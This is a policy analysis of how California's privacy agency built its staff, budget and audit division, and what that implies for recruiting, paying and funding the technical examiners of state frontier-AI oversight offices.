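Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Provides Update on Board Activities* (2021) reported that the board planned a closed session that September to consider appointing an executive director and a chief privacy auditor. In October the board hired Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, as director, so the agency's first technologist was also its head. The auditor's job stayed empty until February 2026.

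| Year | Money and authorized positions | Staff | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 million for the first fiscal year | None | Voters create the agency in November |
| 2021 | $10 million a year guaranteed | Executive director from October | Board meets in June |
| 2022 | Budget adds initial staff for rulemaking and public awareness | Agency hires in phases | Agency misses July deadline for its first rules |
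| 2023 | Budget adds seven enforcement positions | Five senior managers in place by July | First rules in March; enforcement begins in July |
| 2024 | $14.2 million spent in 2024–25; 52 positions | 17 appointments in the year to January 2025 | First fines on data brokers; executive director resigns |
| 2025 | $15.8 million for 2025–26, later $16.6 million; 53 positions | 43 permanent and 4 temporary in July | First fine under the main privacy law, on Honda, in March |
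| 2026 | $19.7 million for 2026–27; about 63 positions | Recruiting for nine new positions in August | First chief auditor in February; first audit in July |

The 2026 position count is an inference from two documents. In February, Von Chitambira, the agency's deputy director of administration, expected 61 positions for the coming fiscal year (*Administrative & Budget Update*, 2026). The governor then proposed two more positions and $2.2 million for the agency's data deletion website (Assembly Budget Committee, 2026). The final budget includes that money, so the agency probably got the two positions as well.

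The agency finished its first rules in March 2023, missing Proposition 24's deadline of July 2022, even though those rules left out the hardest subjects. Rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, which needed more technical knowledge, were not approved until 2025. A frontier AI agency would have to start with subjects like those.

### How many jobs were empty

In July 2025, CPPA's *Administrative & Budget Update* reported 53 authorized positions, 43 of them held by permanent employees. The agency also had four temporary employees and an intern, but it didn't specify whether the temporary employees filled authorized positions. Ten positions (about 19%) were vacant if none of them did, and six (about 11%) if all four did.

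The lower figure better describes how much work the agency could do that month, but the higher one better describes what it could count on a year later, because California limits temporary work. Some temporary employees can work at most nine months in any twelve, and retired state workers who return can work up to 960 hours a fiscal year, about half of a full-time job. An AI evaluator hired on those terms might build a good test for one model and leave before the next one came out.

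Both figures are rough because the agency is small. One hire changes the rate by about two percentage points, and one of the 53 positions had existed only since the start of that month.

The agency's spending suggests that vacancies had been higher over the previous year. It spent $7.2 million from the General Fund (general tax revenue) on salaries and benefits in 2024–25 and budgeted $10 million for the same 49 positions in 2025–26. At the budgeted cost per position, the earlier spending would have paid for about 35 people, leaving nearly 30% of the positions vacant. Raises and cautious budgeting could explain part of the gap, so the true vacancy rate was probably lower.

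The agency may well have spent the salary money for its empty positions on contractors and other costs. Operating expenses paid from the General Fund were $3.8 million in 2024–25, while the next year's budget for them was only $743,000, a drop about as large as the rise in salaries. If so, the agency's total spending would have looked normal while a large share of its positions was empty. A legislature that wants to know whether an AI office has its experts should ask for the number of people in each type of job, not just the budget total.

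### Lawyers first

The CPPA gained the power to enforce California's strengthened privacy law on July 1, 2023. Mondaq's *CPPA’s Deputy Director of Enforcement Promises Vigorous Action by Expanded Enforcement Staff* reported that the agency planned to start by hiring three enforcement attorneys and an assistant chief counsel. The 2023 state budget included seven enforcement positions in all.

By April 2025, the agency had filled every enforcement attorney job. But it had done so "without a corresponding increase in technologist staffing," according to the summary of its budget request in the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2025). The agency warned that it couldn't enforce the law vigorously without more technical help for its lawyers in building cases. For example, a company might tell customers that it has stopped selling their data while its website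 keeps sending their browsing history to advertisers. To prove the violation, someone has to inspect the web traffic.

The agency requested $700,000 over two years for outside experts, data analysis products and technical infrastructure, but no new technologist positions. The next year, it requested six more enforcement positions, for five attorneys and one analyst (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). The 2026–27 budget paid for those six, a procurement analyst and two positions for the deletion website. So at least seven of the nine new positions went to attorneys and analysts.

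The agency asked for more lawyers because it had too few staff to handle its caseload. Consumers had sent it more than 10,000 complaints since 2023, including more than 6,000 in 2025. Each enforcement attorney had about 58 cases, well above the agency's target. Attorneys also spent about a quarter of their time on the first review of complaints because there weren't enough other staff to do it. Thousands of cases were waiting for an investigation, and for more than a year the agency had been moving staff from ordinary privacy investigations to Delete Act cases.

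These numbers are strong evidence to give a budget committee. The need for technologists is harder to demonstrate because nobody can count the violations an agency missed for lack of someone to inspect the system. Frontier AI offices will probably face the same problem. An office that receives 40 incident reports can easily show that it needs another person to read them, but it will struggle to show that a model had a dangerous ability that neither its developer nor the state noticed.

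### How many people can inspect a system

The CPPA's staffing totals don't separate technologists from lawyers and analysts, so it is unclear how many of its staff can inspect a system, though some clearly can. In September 2025, its enforcement chief, Michael Macko, described a team that included computer science PhDs, former prosecutors and in-house company lawyers, according to Mondaq's *A New Era of Privacy Enforcement*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported that the enforcement division had "embedded technical experts" by May 2026, and the new Audits Division employs research technologists.

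If each division has at least two, the agency has four or more technologists. The upper limit is harder to estimate, but the agency had only 53 authorized positions when it formed the Audits Division, and those also had to cover lawyers, managers, analysts, public outreach and administration. It seems unlikely that more than 15 of the people in those positions could inspect a company's systems themselves. Even the low case in the earlier worked example needed 25 people to examine frontier models directly.

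Chief auditor, a position Proposition 24 required the agency to fill, is the only senior specialist job with a detailed hiring timeline. There is no comparable record of how long each technologist job stayed open. Applications for the chief auditor civil service examination closed on December 20, 2024, more than three years after the board first planned to discuss the job. Only 14 people applied, compared with 35 for the agency's chief information officer job that March. The agency announced on February 3, 2026, that it had chosen Sabrina Boyson Ross (CalPrivacy, *California Privacy Protection Agency Names Sabrina Boyson Ross as Chief Auditor*, 2026).

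More than 13 months passed between the application deadline and that announcement. The executive director's departure may have contributed to the delay. Soltani announced his resignation in November 2024 (Privacy World, *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape*, 2024), and his successor, Tom Kemp, didn't start until April 2025. Hiring would have been slow anyway if few of the 14 applicants were suitable.

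### What the Audits Division does

Work moved much faster after Ross arrived, and within six months she had hired a team and started an audit. In August 2026, Duball reported in *What to expect from CalPrivacy's Audits Division* that the division was fully staffed and able to run several audits at once. Its two main kinds of employee were technologists and auditors who are experts in process.

"Fully staffed" probably means that the division had filled its available jobs, which may be few. None of the nine new positions in the 2026–27 budget were for audits, so the division's staff presumably came from the agency's existing 53 positions. The August *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026) listed developing the audit team as a subject for the next budget, which suggests that the agency wants more people.

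The division's first audit covers app-based transportation, delivery and other gig work companies. It will check whether the companies fully answer workers' and customers' requests for their personal data within 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms* (2026). For example, drivers need that data to dispute an algorithm's shutdown of their accounts.

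An audit starts with a letter and requests for documents, written answers or interviews, then moves to follow-up questions and technical tests. The auditors then send the company a draft report with proposed fixes and discuss any disagreements before finishing it. Ross (2026) explained in *Audits Update* that audits can be unannounced, and that the agency can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant if a company refuses to cooperate.

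This is direct examination, but much easier than examining a frontier model for catastrophic risk. An auditor can open a test account, request its data and see whether the company's answer includes the account's trips. Auditors have no such simple check for a model's instructions for growing a pathogen.

The division is starting to work on questions closer to AI evaluation. In August it asked outside researchers how to test whether an AI model can infer personal attributes and act on them, and how models leak personal information. CalPrivacy (2026) said the request would help build its audit methods. Asking researchers for ideas is sensible for a small team, but it also means some of the methods the division needs don't exist yet.

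The agency's workload will grow from April 2028, when companies with annual revenue above $100 million must start certifying to it that they have completed a cybersecurity audit, and businesses must start filing information about their risk assessments. Ross told Duball that she expected many thousands of submissions and was still working out what was feasible. Illinois will receive the results of frontier AI audits in a similar way, but from only a few companies.

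### What the State Personnel Board found

Civil service rules are often blamed for slow hiring. The State Personnel Board, which enforces those rules in California, found in its *Compliance Review Report* (2025) that the CPPA mostly had no trouble following them. The agency complied with the rules on examinations, appointments and salaries in every case the reviewers checked.

The CPPA made 17 appointments in the year to January 2025, about a third of its authorized positions. The state's Department of General Services handles the agency's personnel work, which must have helped. At the CPPA's hiring rate, the eight positions in the SB 53 estimate would take about six months to fill, if the jobs were similar.

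Reviewers looked at eight of the California Privacy Protection Agency's 17 appointments and found legal staff, analysts, managers and an information officer, but no technologists. The review is therefore good evidence that a small California agency can hire for ordinary job classifications, but it provides very little evidence about how one would hire AI evaluators. The reviewers also checked only whether the agency followed the rules, not how long hiring took or how good the new employees were.

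The board did find that some employees had not received a performance appraisal and that a few had missed required training in ethics, harassment prevention or management. In an agency this size, those gaps probably reflect a shortage of administrative staff. The agency told legislators in 2026 that its business operations office had one analyst and one supervisor, and that purchasing was running late. An AI office will have the same problem if it spends its whole budget on engineers and hires no one to handle administrative work such as buying computing time.

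The failing most relevant to AI was that the agency hired a company for $2 million of media and outreach work without first notifying the unions whose members might do that kind of work. California's constitution limits contracting out work that state employees have customarily done, with exceptions for new state functions, urgent or temporary work, and services that the civil service can't provide. Testing a frontier model would probably qualify for an exception. Contractors could help GovOps start sooner, but it would still normally have to notify the unions before signing a contract.

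### Protected money and its limits

Proposition 24 guaranteed the CPPA $10 million a year from the General Fund, adjusted for the cost of living. Most new agencies have no such guarantee. By 2026–27, its General Fund budget was $12.6 million. The guarantee let the agency plan years ahead, which matters to candidates deciding whether to leave a secure job for a new agency. It also means that a lack of money for the positions doesn't explain the agency's vacancies. In July 2025, it had funding for 53 positions but permanent employees in only 43.

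The guarantee doesn't pay for much growth, though. The agency's total budget rose by $3.1 million in 2026–27, and about 93% of the increase came from data broker fees and the fund that holds privacy penalties. These sources have also caused problems.

The agency couldn't spend the fines it collected without the legislature's approval. The fines went into a state fund meant mainly to cover enforcement costs, but as of April 2025 the legislature had never released the money for that purpose. At the end of each fiscal year, 91% of the remaining money went into an investment whose principal the state couldn't spend, and the rest went to grants. A change proposed in 2025 would give 95% of enforcement revenue to the agency that brought the case, though the agency would still need the legislature's approval to spend it. GovOps will also need that approval to spend the fees it collects under AB 1405.

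In 2026 the agency also expected to run short of cash from registration fees in the first six months of the fiscal year, because data brokers don't pay them until January. The governor proposed letting it borrow up to $1 million from the penalty fund to cover the gap. The AI auditor registry could have a bigger gap in its first year, since GovOps has to build it before any auditor can pay to join.

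Dividing the agency's whole 2026–27 budget by its 63 positions gives about $313,000 per position, compared with $250,000 in the SB 53 estimate. The higher figure includes advertising and contracts for the deletion website, which an AI office wouldn't need, and rent, purchasing and management, which an independent agency has to pay for itself. The two attorneys requested for Delete Act cases would cost $284,000 each in their first year. So $250,000 is a fair average for a mixed team.

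### What carries over to frontier AI

GovOps, OES and New York's Department of Financial Services would face only part of the CPPA's start-up delay, because they already have directors, lawyers, offices and personnel staff. The CPPA had to find all of these, and in 2025 it was still subleasing about 1,000 square feet in Sacramento. The existing agencies should therefore be able to begin document review much faster than the CPPA began enforcing its law.

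The delay in finding a specialist leader is harder to avoid. SB 813 gave GovOps a little under 16 months from its signing to write the criteria for IVOs. If GovOps had started looking for a leader on the day of the signing and taken 13 months, as the CPPA did after closing applications for chief auditor, the new leader would have had barely two months before the deadline. GovOps could use contractors or borrowed staff in the meantime, but they would then have written most of the criteria that the leader would have to apply.

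CPPA's retention record is encouraging, at least for managers and lawyers. Its *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) lists five senior officials at the July 2023 board meeting. Soltani had left by mid-2026, but the general counsel and the deputy directors for administration, policy and enforcement still held their jobs. A state can keep experienced people when the work interests them, but none of those four is a technologist, and AI companies don't generally compete for deputy directors of administration.

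A frontier AI office would mostly avoid the CPPA's backlog. The CPPA had more than 575 registered data brokers by May 2026, as Kemp told the board in CPPA's *Meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2026), and its privacy law covers thousands of other businesses. At the same meeting, board member Nicole Ozer thanked employees for doing "an immense amount of work with such a slim staff." The AI office might have five to ten developers to watch, and it won't need dozens of lawyers to sort through thousands of consumer complaints unless legislators give it that job too.

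However, a backlog would be much more dangerous at an AI office than at the CPPA. If the CPPA postpones an investigation, a company may go on mishandling data for another year, but the agency can still fine it later. People could die if an AI office is slow to read a report that a model has escaped its developer's control, which is another reason for the office to keep some spare staff.

The pool of candidates is also probably smaller for frontier AI testing than for privacy auditing. Ross had worked in privacy since 2009, with jobs at Apple, Meta, Uber and the driving technology company Nauto. Law firms and companies employ many people with similar experience, and some will take a state job. Few people have spent even five years testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The search for a chief privacy auditor drew only 14 applicants, and a search for someone to lead frontier model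 testing could easily draw fewer qualified people than that.

The CPPA hasn't had to test frontier models, so its experience is reason for optimism mainly about staffing document review and, to a lesser extent, auditor oversight, which mostly requires good auditors and a few engineers. The CPPA has been slow to add technologists, which is a bad sign for direct examination of frontier models. That work would need more technologists, who would be harder to find, and licensing a model would be harder still.

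### Other privacy regulators

California is unusual. Macko described the CPPA's enforcement division as the largest in the United States dedicated solely to privacy. Just over twenty states had broad privacy laws by May 2026, and nearly all leave enforcement to an attorney general whose office has many other jobs. Some attorneys general employ technical staff, such as the internet and technology analysts in New York who work with lawyers on privacy cases. But attorneys general rarely publish how many technical staff they have.

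Europe is a better comparison because its countries have had dedicated privacy regulators for decades. In *Europe's Governments Are Failing the GDPR* (2020), the browser company Brave counted the technical specialists at 28 national authorities and found that only a handful had more than ten. Britain's authority, the largest, had about 680 staff, but only about 3% of them (roughly 20 people) focused on technical privacy problems. In January 2023, France's authority announced a new AI department of five people.

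Those counts are old, and many European authorities have probably hired more technologists since, but they suggest that a small technical staff is normal for privacy regulators rather than a failure specific to California. The CPPA may have a higher share of technologists than the British authority did, since two technologists among 53 positions would already be nearly 4%. It also had guaranteed funding, a technologist as its first director, and offices near many of the companies that train people for this work. Most other states would start with fewer advantages and probably take longer to build a team of the same size.

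## State pay and hiring rules against the market for AI experts

In early 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) sought a research technologist, a kind of specialist it has been slow to add, for its new Audits Division. It offered $9,507 to $12,740 a month, or about $114,000 to $153,000 a year. AI companies and METR, a nonprofit that tests their models for dangerous abilities, offer about $290,000 or more for similar skills. The companies also give their staff shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

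The state seems to have filled the job anyway. Applications closed on March 2, and the Audits Division was fully staffed by August. So a large pay gap doesn't always stop a state from hiring a privacy technologist, though it could still prevent a state from hiring people who can test a frontier model, or from keeping them for more than a year or two.

### Salaries

The CPPA's research technologist looks for weaknesses in how companies protect personal data, analyzes their algorithms, builds research tools and testifies about audit findings. Two company jobs are fairly similar. OpenAI offers $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in safety and privacy. Anthropic offers $320,000 to $485,000 for an expert in privacy-preserving machine learning, which means training models without exposing the personal information in their data.

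Examining frontier models directly takes people with other skills, who cost at least as much. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would measure and reduce harmful behavior by AI agents. Serendipath's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* (2026) is a job-board copy of an Anthropic advertisement for an evaluation engineer. Anthropic also hires for red teams, which attack a company's own systems to find their weaknesses. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* would build autonomous AI systems and defenses against them, and its *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) would attack the company's products the way a criminal might. At the nonprofit METR, the *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* would run tests on new models, and the *Platform Engineer, Application Security* would work on security.

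| Employer and job | Advertised yearly salary | Lowest salary compared with the CPPA's |
|---|---|---|
| CalPrivacy, research technologist | $114,000–$153,000 | 1.0 times |
| METR, running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI, safety and privacy | $295,000–$445,000 | 2.6 times |
| Anthropic, privacy-preserving machine learning | $320,000–$485,000 | 2.8 times |
| Serendipath, model evaluations at Anthropic | $320,000–$485,000 | 2.8 times |
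| Anthropic, red team for products | $320,000–$405,000 | 2.8 times |
| Anthropic, frontier red team | $320,000–$850,000 | 2.8 times |
| METR, application security | $328,000–$579,000 | 2.9 times |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | 3.3 times |

Some of this gap reflects seniority. CalPrivacy lists two years of relevant experience as desirable, while Anthropic wants its product red teamer to have a record of discovering new kinds of attack, backed by published work. But OpenAI doesn't require prior safety experience for its agent safety job. A strong machine learning engineer who has never worked on safety could apply to OpenAI or the state, and the state would pay about $266,000 less in the first year.

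METR is probably the best comparison for a government agency. It is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to offer, and it attracts people who care about its mission. Even so, its *Careers* page offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. An older advertisement offered $158,000 to $276,000, and METR's lowest advertised salary has since risen by about 80%, although the two jobs may not be equivalent. This suggests that even an employer with a good cause can't hire evaluators for much less than the labs pay. However, METR may have been able to hire good people for less and chosen not to try.

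State pay looks much better next to university pay. A new postdoctoral researcher on the National Institutes of Health scale earned about $62,000 in 2025, and assistant professors of computer science typically earn a bit over $100,000 for a nine-month academic year, which they can top up with summer grants. A virologist finishing a postdoc might see $114,000 as a big raise. States should therefore find it easier to hire the biologists who judge whether a model's advice would work than the engineers who elicit it, because even engineers now at universities can go to METR or OpenAI.

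Paying market salaries would raise the earlier budget estimates. The $250,000 budgeted per position is less than METR's lowest salary, before benefits or equipment. The middle case for direct examination had 142 staff and cost $35 million a year. If 70% of them were technical experts costing $400,000 each with overhead, and the rest still cost $250,000, the total would be about $50 million.

### Shares, pensions and other benefits

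None of the salaries above include shares. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The figures for its British subsidiary are similar. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that the subsidiary had 110 staff on average. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* splits the total into £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person.

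These averages exaggerate what a typical safety researcher gets. A few star researchers with enormous packages can raise an average a lot, and employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company allows it. But even a researcher who got a tenth of the $1.5 million average would receive $150,000 a year in shares, more than the CPPA technologist's whole starting salary.

The state's main answer to this is a pension. CalPrivacy's *Career Opportunities* promises one from CalPERS, California's public retirement system, along with access to ordinary retirement savings plans. New CalPERS members who retire at 62 generally earn 2% of their final average salary for each year of work. One year at the technologist's starting salary would therefore add about $2,300 a year to the pension. Someone who collected that for 20 years would get $46,000, partly from their own contributions.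 Even adding the full $46,000 to the starting salary, which is far too generous, gives only $160,000, or 56% of METR's lowest salary.

METR also matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary, or about $23,000 a year for someone earning $286,000. A state employee who leaves within five years usually doesn't qualify for a pension and gets only their contributions back with interest. The pension is therefore a good reason for a 45-year-old to stay until retirement, but it does little to attract a 28-year-old engineer who would join for two years.

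The other state benefits are useful but not decisive. State employees can qualify for a federal program that cancels the rest of their student loans after ten years of payments, although staff at METR, a nonprofit, can probably qualify too. A permanent civil service job is much harder to lose than a job at an AI company. The CPPA technologist works from 8 to 5 on weekdays. When OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 plus shares, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants, "This will be a stressful job." Some good people would take a large pay cut to see their children in the evening, so a state should mention the hours when it recruits.

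### The hiring rules

Civil service rules add to the pay problem, though some of them matter much more than others.

California has no civil service classification for machine learning research, so CalPrivacy hired its technologist as an Information Technology Specialist III, a classification that also covers senior staff who run networks and databases. It is the top grade for IT specialists, so an engineer who wants more than $153,000 would normally have to become a manager. *New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building ‘AI Resilience Cohorts’* (Soto and Downing, 2026) calls classification systems and hiring timelines real obstacles to bringing AI talent into government. CalPrivacy gave the job its own working title and asked for experience in privacy research, which helps the right people find the job but doesn't raise the pay.

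**Starting pay.** CalPrivacy hires people new to state service at the minimum of the range, so an outside expert should expect $114,000. Reaching the top would take six years with the usual 5% annual raises. California's personnel department can approve a higher starting salary for someone with extraordinary qualifications or for a job that is hard to fill. An AI office should ask for this approval before it advertises, because candidates who see $114,000 may never apply. Approval could add at most about $39,000 a year, which would still leave most of the gap with market pay.

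**Selection and delay.** Outside candidates must pass a state examination before getting an offer, although they can take it after the interview. The application for the CPPA technologist job also required a statement of up to three pages describing past experience, and a résumé was optional. METR uses some combination of coding tests, take-home tasks, interviews and a paid work trial of about two days. Its process isn't obviously quicker, but it tests whether candidates can do the job, while the state's written statement mostly shows how well they can describe past work. An agency could add a practical test at the interview stage if it scored every candidate the same way.

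State employees whose jobs are at risk also get priority, and CalPrivacy considers other applicants only if none of them apply. Few of these employees could test a language model, but many might meet the minimum requirements of a general IT classification. A separate classification for AI evaluation would make it less likely that priority goes to someone who can't do the work.

California's remote-work rules are about as flexible as its competitors'. CalPrivacy allows the technologist to work partly from home and lists offices in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Sacramento. Another 2026 job, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Analyst II*, requires the employee to live in California and allows up to three days a week at home, subject to future return-to-office orders. OpenAI requires three days a week in its San Francisco office for the agent safety job, and METR wants its technical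 staff in Berkeley for three to five. Anthropic normally requires only a quarter of working time in an office, but its frontier red team hires only in San Francisco. The state's main disadvantage is that a governor could tighten its rules for everyone at once.

Visa sponsorship is a serious problem for state hiring. CalPrivacy won't sponsor a visa for its technologist, while Anthropic sponsors visas and METR, a nonprofit, thinks it probably can. Some nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. More than half of the people who earn computer science doctorates at American universities hold temporary visas. A state that won't sponsor them loses many of the youngest researchers, who are the most likely to accept its salary.

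**Financial disclosure and shares.** The technologist must file a public statement of financial interests, called Form 700, within 30 days of starting and every year after. The form takes an afternoon. The larger problem is that California officials can't take part in a decision that would materially affect a company in which they have a significant investment. An engineer who joins from OpenAI with $1 million in its shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about OpenAI, which would probably be one of the most important developers the office examines.

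New hires may struggle to sell their shares in an AI company because the shares may not trade publicly. Selling can also be expensive because state officials don't get the tax deferral that federal officials can often use when they sell to avoid a conflict. Anyone who leaves a company early also loses the shares they haven't yet earned. A state can't fix much of this, and it shouldn't relax the conflict rule just to recruit, since an examiner who profits when a model is approved is worse than a vacancy. It could let new hires examine other developers for a year while they sell.

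### What surveys say about what researchers want

Survey results offer some hope that experts would accept less money for public work. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. Most felt positive or neutral, and they were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. But people could work on such projects without leaving their company jobs, so the results don't show how many would give up half their salary to work for a state. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the surge in pay that followed.

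The newer evidence mostly concerns states that want to use AI. Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025) draws on interviews with AI leads in 13 states and with other experts, including university career advisers. It claims that more young technical people want government jobs than governments are hiring, because the two sides don't find each other. Yet *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a survey in which six in ten public sector professionals named the AI skills gap as their biggest obstacle to using AI tools.

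Many recent graduates may want to help a state agency choose a chatbot, even if almost nobody available can work out whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Govern For America places graduates in state jobs through its own fellowship, which gives it a reason to believe in an untapped supply. Its claim is still useful for document review, which a bright graduate working with an experienced lawyer could do well.

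Applications are better evidence than opinions because applying takes some effort. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Soto and Downing's proposal, announced in October 2026 that its AI safety fellowship had drawn 3,700 applicants. If 1% of them were good enough to test frontier models and willing to work for a state, that would be 37 people, more than the low case for direct examination needs. The 1% is a guess, and many fellowship applicants would never take a permanent state job. But a state needs only a few dozen experts, so it doesn't matter much if the average AI researcher isn't interested.

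Stated preferences are useful for finding out what puts candidates off, but they are bad at predicting how people trade one thing against another. If most candidates say they wouldn't join an agency without access to unreleased models, the agency should try to get that access before it recruits. But almost anyone will say in a survey that meaningful work matters more than money, because saying so commits them to nothing, and actual behavior looks more mixed. According to NDTV Profit, Meta drew more than 20 people from OpenAI in 2025 with a recruitment drive that included some enormous offers. OpenAI gave some of its technical staff one-off bonuses in response, so it clearly didn't expect interesting work alone to keep them.

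### Paying experts outside the normal scale

To compete for AI experts, a state could exempt a small group of them from its ordinary pay scale. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, both pay well above normal government rates. Congress has also exempted several federal financial regulators from the general federal pay scale.

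The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Lawyers and accountants were leaving for law firms and Wall Street, and the SEC also paid less than the federal banking regulators. In 2002 Congress let the SEC leave the general federal pay scale and match those regulators' pay, and its turnover fell over the next few years.

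Higher pay probably explains some of the improvement in retention, but it's hard to say how much. The stock market had crashed and the economy had gone through a recession, so employees had fewer private jobs to leave for. AI companies are still hiring heavily, so a state that raised salaries today might see a smaller effect. But the SEC raised pay only to the level of other regulators, still far below Wall Street, which suggests that an agency can improve retention without matching private salaries.

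Raising pay would be cheap for a small team. Paying 25 experts $290,000 each instead of $153,000 would cost about $3.4 million more a year, plus some extra for benefits. The higher salary would match the bottom of METR's range but still fall far short of pay at companies that give shares.

The usual objection to paying AI evaluators more is that it's unfair to other state employees. A CPPA attorney with 58 cases might reasonably resent an engineer who earns twice as much, and unions may ask why their members can't have the same pay. But California already makes exceptions for people it would otherwise struggle to hire. It lets CalPERS set special pay for its investment staff, and it pays many prison psychiatrists more than $250,000. An exception for AI evaluators is at least as justified, since only a few dozen would get the higher rate.

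Despite the salaries it offered prison psychiatrists, the state still had so many vacant mental health jobs in its prisons that a federal judge held it in contempt in 2024. High pay doesn't make up for a job people don't want to do, and an AI office that paid $290,000 but couldn't get access to models or buy computing time would probably still lose its best engineers.

### Fellowships and secondments

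Fellowships let a state bring in experts without creating permanent jobs. Soto and Downing propose that states start with six early-career technologists, each on a ten-month placement with a $65,000 stipend. The program would cost $450,000, including $60,000 for administration. States could hire the fellows as contractors or temporary employees, which would avoid the classification problem. The stipend is higher than entry-level IT pay in New Jersey, which is about $54,000 to $62,000, partly because fellows wouldn't get employee benefits.

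There is little evidence yet about how well this works for AI. No state has used the federal workforce money that Soto and Downing suggest for such a fellowship. The fellows they propose would mainly help states use AI responsibly, and people at that level would need a lot of supervision before they could test a frontier model. The fellowships would also last only ten months, so an office that relied on fellows for 25 technical jobs would need 30 new ones every year and would lose each one at about the time they became useful.

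California already has fellowship programs to build on. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes a revamped science and technology fellowship that will place more AI experts in state agencies or the legislature. The CPPA's own honors fellowship lasts a year but is open only to new lawyers. Creating a version for engineers would be easy and would let the agency see people's work before offering them permanent jobs.

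Siegel Singh also gives an example of what can go wrong without technical staff. A 2023 law required California's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use. The department polled agencies with two emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh gives several counterexamples, including the state's unemployment program, which uses an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud. She blames a shortage of technical talent, which is plausible, though the department may also have read "high-risk" very narrowly. Even a fellow with a year's experience might have noticed that the department's answer was wrong. An AI office that asked developers about incidents in the same way could get a similar answer.

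Private money can pay for fellowships while an agency waits for its budget. State technology leaders told Govern For America that they expected to wait several budget cycles for new AI jobs. But donors with a stake in AI could end up paying the people who oversee it. A state can avoid most of this risk by refusing money from any developer it regulates and publishing the name of every funder. It would still have to watch for donors who hold large investments in those developers.

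On a secondment, a university professor or researcher can work for an agency for a year or two while the university keeps paying their salary and the agency reimburses the university. The civil service pay range doesn't apply because the university sets the pay. The university can also sponsor a visa, although lawyers would need to check that the visa covers work at a state agency. The National Science Foundation has long filled many of its technical posts with academics on temporary assignments, so a public body can rely on borrowed experts if it has permanent staff to keep the agency running.

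The best objection to secondments is that academics have conflicts of interest too. AI companies fund university research and give professors free computing time, and a professor may want one of them to hire a student. An agency can require academics to make the same disclosures as employees and keep them away from any developer that funds their lab. This works better for a methods group than for a single examiner. If a professor helps design the state's test for dangerous biology and someone else runs it on each model, the professor's ties to one developer do less damage.

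I expect secondments to be the most useful of these arrangements for overseeing auditors, because setting good standards takes deep expertise for a short time and maintaining them takes much less work.

### Charging the companies

The industry assessments in New York and Illinois could pay for higher salaries. If eight developers split the $50 million cost of the middle case equally, each would pay about $6.3 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue but 1.25% for one just above the $500 million threshold, so it would make sense to base the assessments on revenue.

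New York could collect all $50 million and still be unable to pay an engineer more than the job's classification allows. An assessment helps recruitment only if the legislature also approves the positions and a higher salary range. Even then, funded jobs can stay empty, as some did at the CPPA.

When a law sets the charge that funds a regulator, the companies it oversees can't choose how much to pay or stop paying after a harsh report. If they could, there would be a serious risk of the regulator going easy on them. They can still lobby the legislature to shrink the office's budget, and with only eight payers, they could easily organize. But they could lobby against a tax-funded budget too, and legislators would then have to weigh the office against every other use of the money.

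Federal grants are another possible source of funding. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a three-year, $55 million pilot that would spend part of the money on recruiting and retaining state and local AI staff. However, the grants would support governments' own uses of AI, so a frontier AI office would benefit only if it shared staff with those projects.

### Leaving for the companies they oversee

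Every remedy that brings good engineers into a state agency also makes them more attractive to AI companies. An engineer who has spent two years testing frontier models for California would be an excellent hire for Anthropic, at twice the salary or more.

This could make examiners too gentle, because they don't want to annoy a future employer. It could also make them tougher, because finding a flaw that the company missed is a good way to impress it. Some evidence comes from the SEC, where Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Their results mostly suggest that the prospect of a private job encourages lawyers to enforce the law more aggressively, although they found signs of leniency in some cases.

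AI offices are more exposed to the problem than the SEC. SEC lawyers usually leave for one of hundreds of law firms, but an AI examiner might have only five to ten possible employers among frontier developers, and the office would be examining all of them. Supervisors would also find a weak model test harder to spot than a weak lawsuit, because nothing shows that an examiner stopped looking a day early.

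California already bars officials from taking part in decisions about a company while they negotiate a job with it, and many of them can't accept payment to lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule stops an examiner from joining a developer the week after approving its safety tests. The state could ban that for a year or two, but a long ban would badly hurt recruitment, because engineers who joined the office would take a pay cut and then be shut out of most of the best-paid jobs in the field after leaving.

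A narrower rule makes more sense. The state could bar former examiners from working on any model they examined and, for a short period, from dealing with the agency on their new employer's behalf. The agency could also rotate examiners between developers and have two people sign off on each result. These measures take some staff time but don't require anyone to give up their career.

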